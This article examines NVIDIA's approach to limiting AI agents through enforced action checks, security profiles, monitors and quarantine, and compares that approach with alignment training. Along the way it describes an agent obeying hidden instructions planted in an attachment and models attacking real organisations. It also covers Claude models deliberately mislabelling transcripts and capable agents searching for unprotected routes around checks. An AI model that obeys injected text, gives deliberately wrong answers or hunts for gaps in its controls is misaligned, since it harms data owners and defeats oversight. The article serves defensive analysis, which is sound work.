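The argument for limits is that an agent can affect the world only through actions, such as opening a file or sending a message. If every action has to pass a check that the agent cannot alter, and the check depends only on the action and who is requesting it, then the agent's reasons don't affect the result. A defender can therefore block a harmful action without knowing whether an attacker manipulated the agent, the agent made a mistake or it had an aim of its own.

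The Japanese technology site ITmedia describes an example from another NVIDIA post. An agent that updates customer records reads an attachment containing hidden instructions to send those records to an outsider. The agent obeys, but a network rule blocks the transfer because the agent has permission only to update records, not to send them anywhere.

In *When a frontier AI model breaks the law, who is accountable?*, the security company Forescout reaches a similar conclusion from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The causes differed, but Forescout says that in both cases instructions described a boundary that the infrastructure did not enforce. It calls its version of the principle "Assume Autonomy".

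The proposal's main practical advantage is speed. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to revise its account of why its models attacked real organisations. A network rule takes effect immediately, and it protects against harmful behaviour even when nobody has identified the cause.

### Four security profiles

NVIDIA describes four profiles for limiting agents, chosen according to each agent's authority, the damage it could do and how likely it is to behave adversarially.

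| Profile | Typical work | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated | Coding with disposable data | No credentials for live systems; restricted network; recorded sessions |
| 2. Connected | Development work that uses approved services | Short-lived identity; masked data; limits on spending and request rates; full logs |
| 3. Production | Changes to live systems or data | Access for one task at a time; independent checks; human approval for high-impact actions |
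| 4. Adversarial | Tests of frontier models, models without safeguards, or simulated attacks | Communications blocked unless specifically allowed; automatic quarantine; strongest isolation |

These profiles are more useful for choosing controls than NVIDIA's autonomy tiers, which rank agents by how hard their path is to predict. Replit's agent could change a live database, so it belonged in the third profile, which would have required a person to approve a deletion. OpenAI's hacking tests belonged in the fourth profile.

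Copilot is harder to classify because it read live company data but changed nothing. The second profile is meant for masked data, and the third is for agents that make changes. A company with a similar assistant should probably use controls from both.

The fourth profile also qualifies the claim that a defender need not know the cause of an agent's action. To choose this profile, a company does not have to explain any particular action, but it does have to estimate whether the agent is likely to work against its limits.

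### Harm through permitted actions

Limits cannot stop a harmful action that the agent has permission to take. An agent that edits customer records might enter one customer's new address in another's file. The change would pass the policy check because the agent's identity is valid, the database is the right one and editing is allowed.

Additional rules help with some of this. A company could cap the number of edits per day, require a second check for changes to bank details and keep old versions of each record. But suppose the agent makes 200 edits a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. A cap of 300 edits would stop it from overwriting the whole database, but the agent would still make one wrong edit a day, and someone would have to notice each error before restoring the old version.

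Deliberate harm can take the same form. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) lists the Claude models' mislabelled transcripts among its research highlights for July 2026. Those models only had to give a wrong answer, which no limit on file or network access would have prevented.

Limits therefore give more or less protection depending on which causes a company faces. The table uses invented figures for an agent that edits customer records. Most injected instructions are to send data out, which the agent isn't permitted to do, while most of its mistakes are bad edits, which it is permitted to make.

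| Cause | Harmful attempts in a year | Share blocked | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 40 | 90% | 4 |
| The agent's mistakes | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| The agent's own aims | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **51%** | **49** |

The limits prevent about half the harm without anyone identifying a cause. Mistakes account for 50% of the attempts but 82% of the remaining harm, so the company would then gain little from stronger limits on outgoing data and much more from preventing bad edits.

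### Gaps, and agents that look for them

NVIDIA acknowledges that checking an agent's actions works only if the checks cover every action, and it calls any route around them a defect in the architecture. It also acknowledges that a policy can be wrong and that an approved connection can have effects outside the intended controls.

The cause matters here too, because limits that are good enough for a careless agent may fail against a capable one that keeps looking for a gap. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible routes is unprotected. A single accidental action has a 0.1% chance of taking an unprotected route, but an agent that tries 2,000 routes independently has an 86% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰).

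NVIDIA adds a second layer called Sentry, which monitors the agent from a separate processor and can isolate it within milliseconds. According to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026), NVIDIA vice-president Justin Boitano said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if AI developers had been using it early to evaluate models. This is plausible because an automatic quarantine would not have depended on staff to act on an alert, but nobody has tested the platform against the same agents.

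Blocking an agent may also lead it to stray, since NVIDIA itself lists blocked actions among the causes. A limit probably works best when the agent also has an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic's research model used such an exit in every rerun that included one.

### The cost in usefulness

NVIDIA's OpenShell, the software that enforces an agent's limits, denies access by default and then grants what the agent's declared task requires, but someone still has to decide what that includes. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told reporters that traditional security does not yet offer a way to determine what a good policy would be. The safest policy would let an agent do nothing, but an agent needs real resources to be useful, and Fernandes considers it hard to give one only the minimum access.

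Boitano said OpenShell lets developers "formally verify" that an agent has enough authority for its job and no more. A formal check can compare an agent's permissions with a written description of the job, but it can't establish that the description is right. For a task such as "find out why sales fell", perhaps no one will know in advance which records the agent will need.

If the policy is too narrow, the agent fails at legitimate work or keeps asking for more access. People may then approve its requests by reflex, as many Claude Code users did, or widen the policy until it rarely blocks anything, so strict limits can also weaken security.

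### Where the cause still matters

Suppose a network rule has blocked an agent from sending customer records to an outside address. The company is safe for now, but what it should do next depends on why the agent tried to send them.

| Cause | Remedy | Likely recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Remove the planted text and look for copies elsewhere | The attacker may try another route |
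| Mistaken address | Correct the address list | The same error may return wherever the list is wrong |
| The agent's own aim | Withdraw the agent and inform the model's developer | Other copies of the model may do the same |

The think tank CNAS (2026) says that compromised and misaligned models can behave alike, and that many of the same tools help with both. But it points out that misalignment can arise in training without an adversary, and may get worse as systems become more capable. A company that recorded only the blocked transfer could not tell whether its next model was likely to be safer or more dangerous.

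Cause also affects who is held responsible for an incident. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, the guidance treats actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted in a model) as instructed, so they fall outside its definition of a control incident. Two identical break-ins could be classified differently, and the victim might not know which classification applied.

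The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agent security as a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share. Dividing that responsibility after an incident requires establishing what each contributed. NVIDIA's design would help because it keeps records where the agent cannot change them. Those records would show what the agent read and did, but not always why.

### NVIDIA's interest and the case for training

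NVIDIA sells hardware for this approach. OpenShell is open source and can be extended to Arm and Intel processors, but Sentry requires supported hardware and runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 processors. The full design described in Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) also uses NVIDIA's systems to run the models and manage the agents.

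Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* identifies a wider commercial interest. OpenShell runs Claude Code, Codex and other companies' agents without modification, so if businesses adopt it as a standard, NVIDIA would control the security boundary around its customers' agents, whoever made them. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also prefers to treat agent safety as an engineering problem rather than a matter for broad regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Nvidia is building AI safety tools*. Earlier in September, NVIDIA had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $13 billion.

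None of this makes the argument wrong, and AISI, which has no such products to sell, reached the same conclusion about test environments. But companies should give less weight to NVIDIA's estimates of what its products would have prevented, and they can apply the principle with other suppliers' tools.

Fernandes called the platform a step in the right direction, but argued that AI companies must also keep investing in alignment while others build protections for when a model misbehaves anyway. Both are needed, as the table of invented figures illustrates, because limits reduce the share of harmful attempts that succeed, while training can reduce the number of attempts. Limits stop none of the harmful edits that the agent has permission to make, so the company has to rely on the agent not to attempt them or on somebody to catch them afterwards.

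Training can't replace limits either, because nobody can yet confirm that it has given a model the right aims. A company could reasonably let a well-trained agent edit records if it capped the edits and kept old versions, but it would have less reason to let the same agent approve its own access to the payment system, however well the agent had done in tests.
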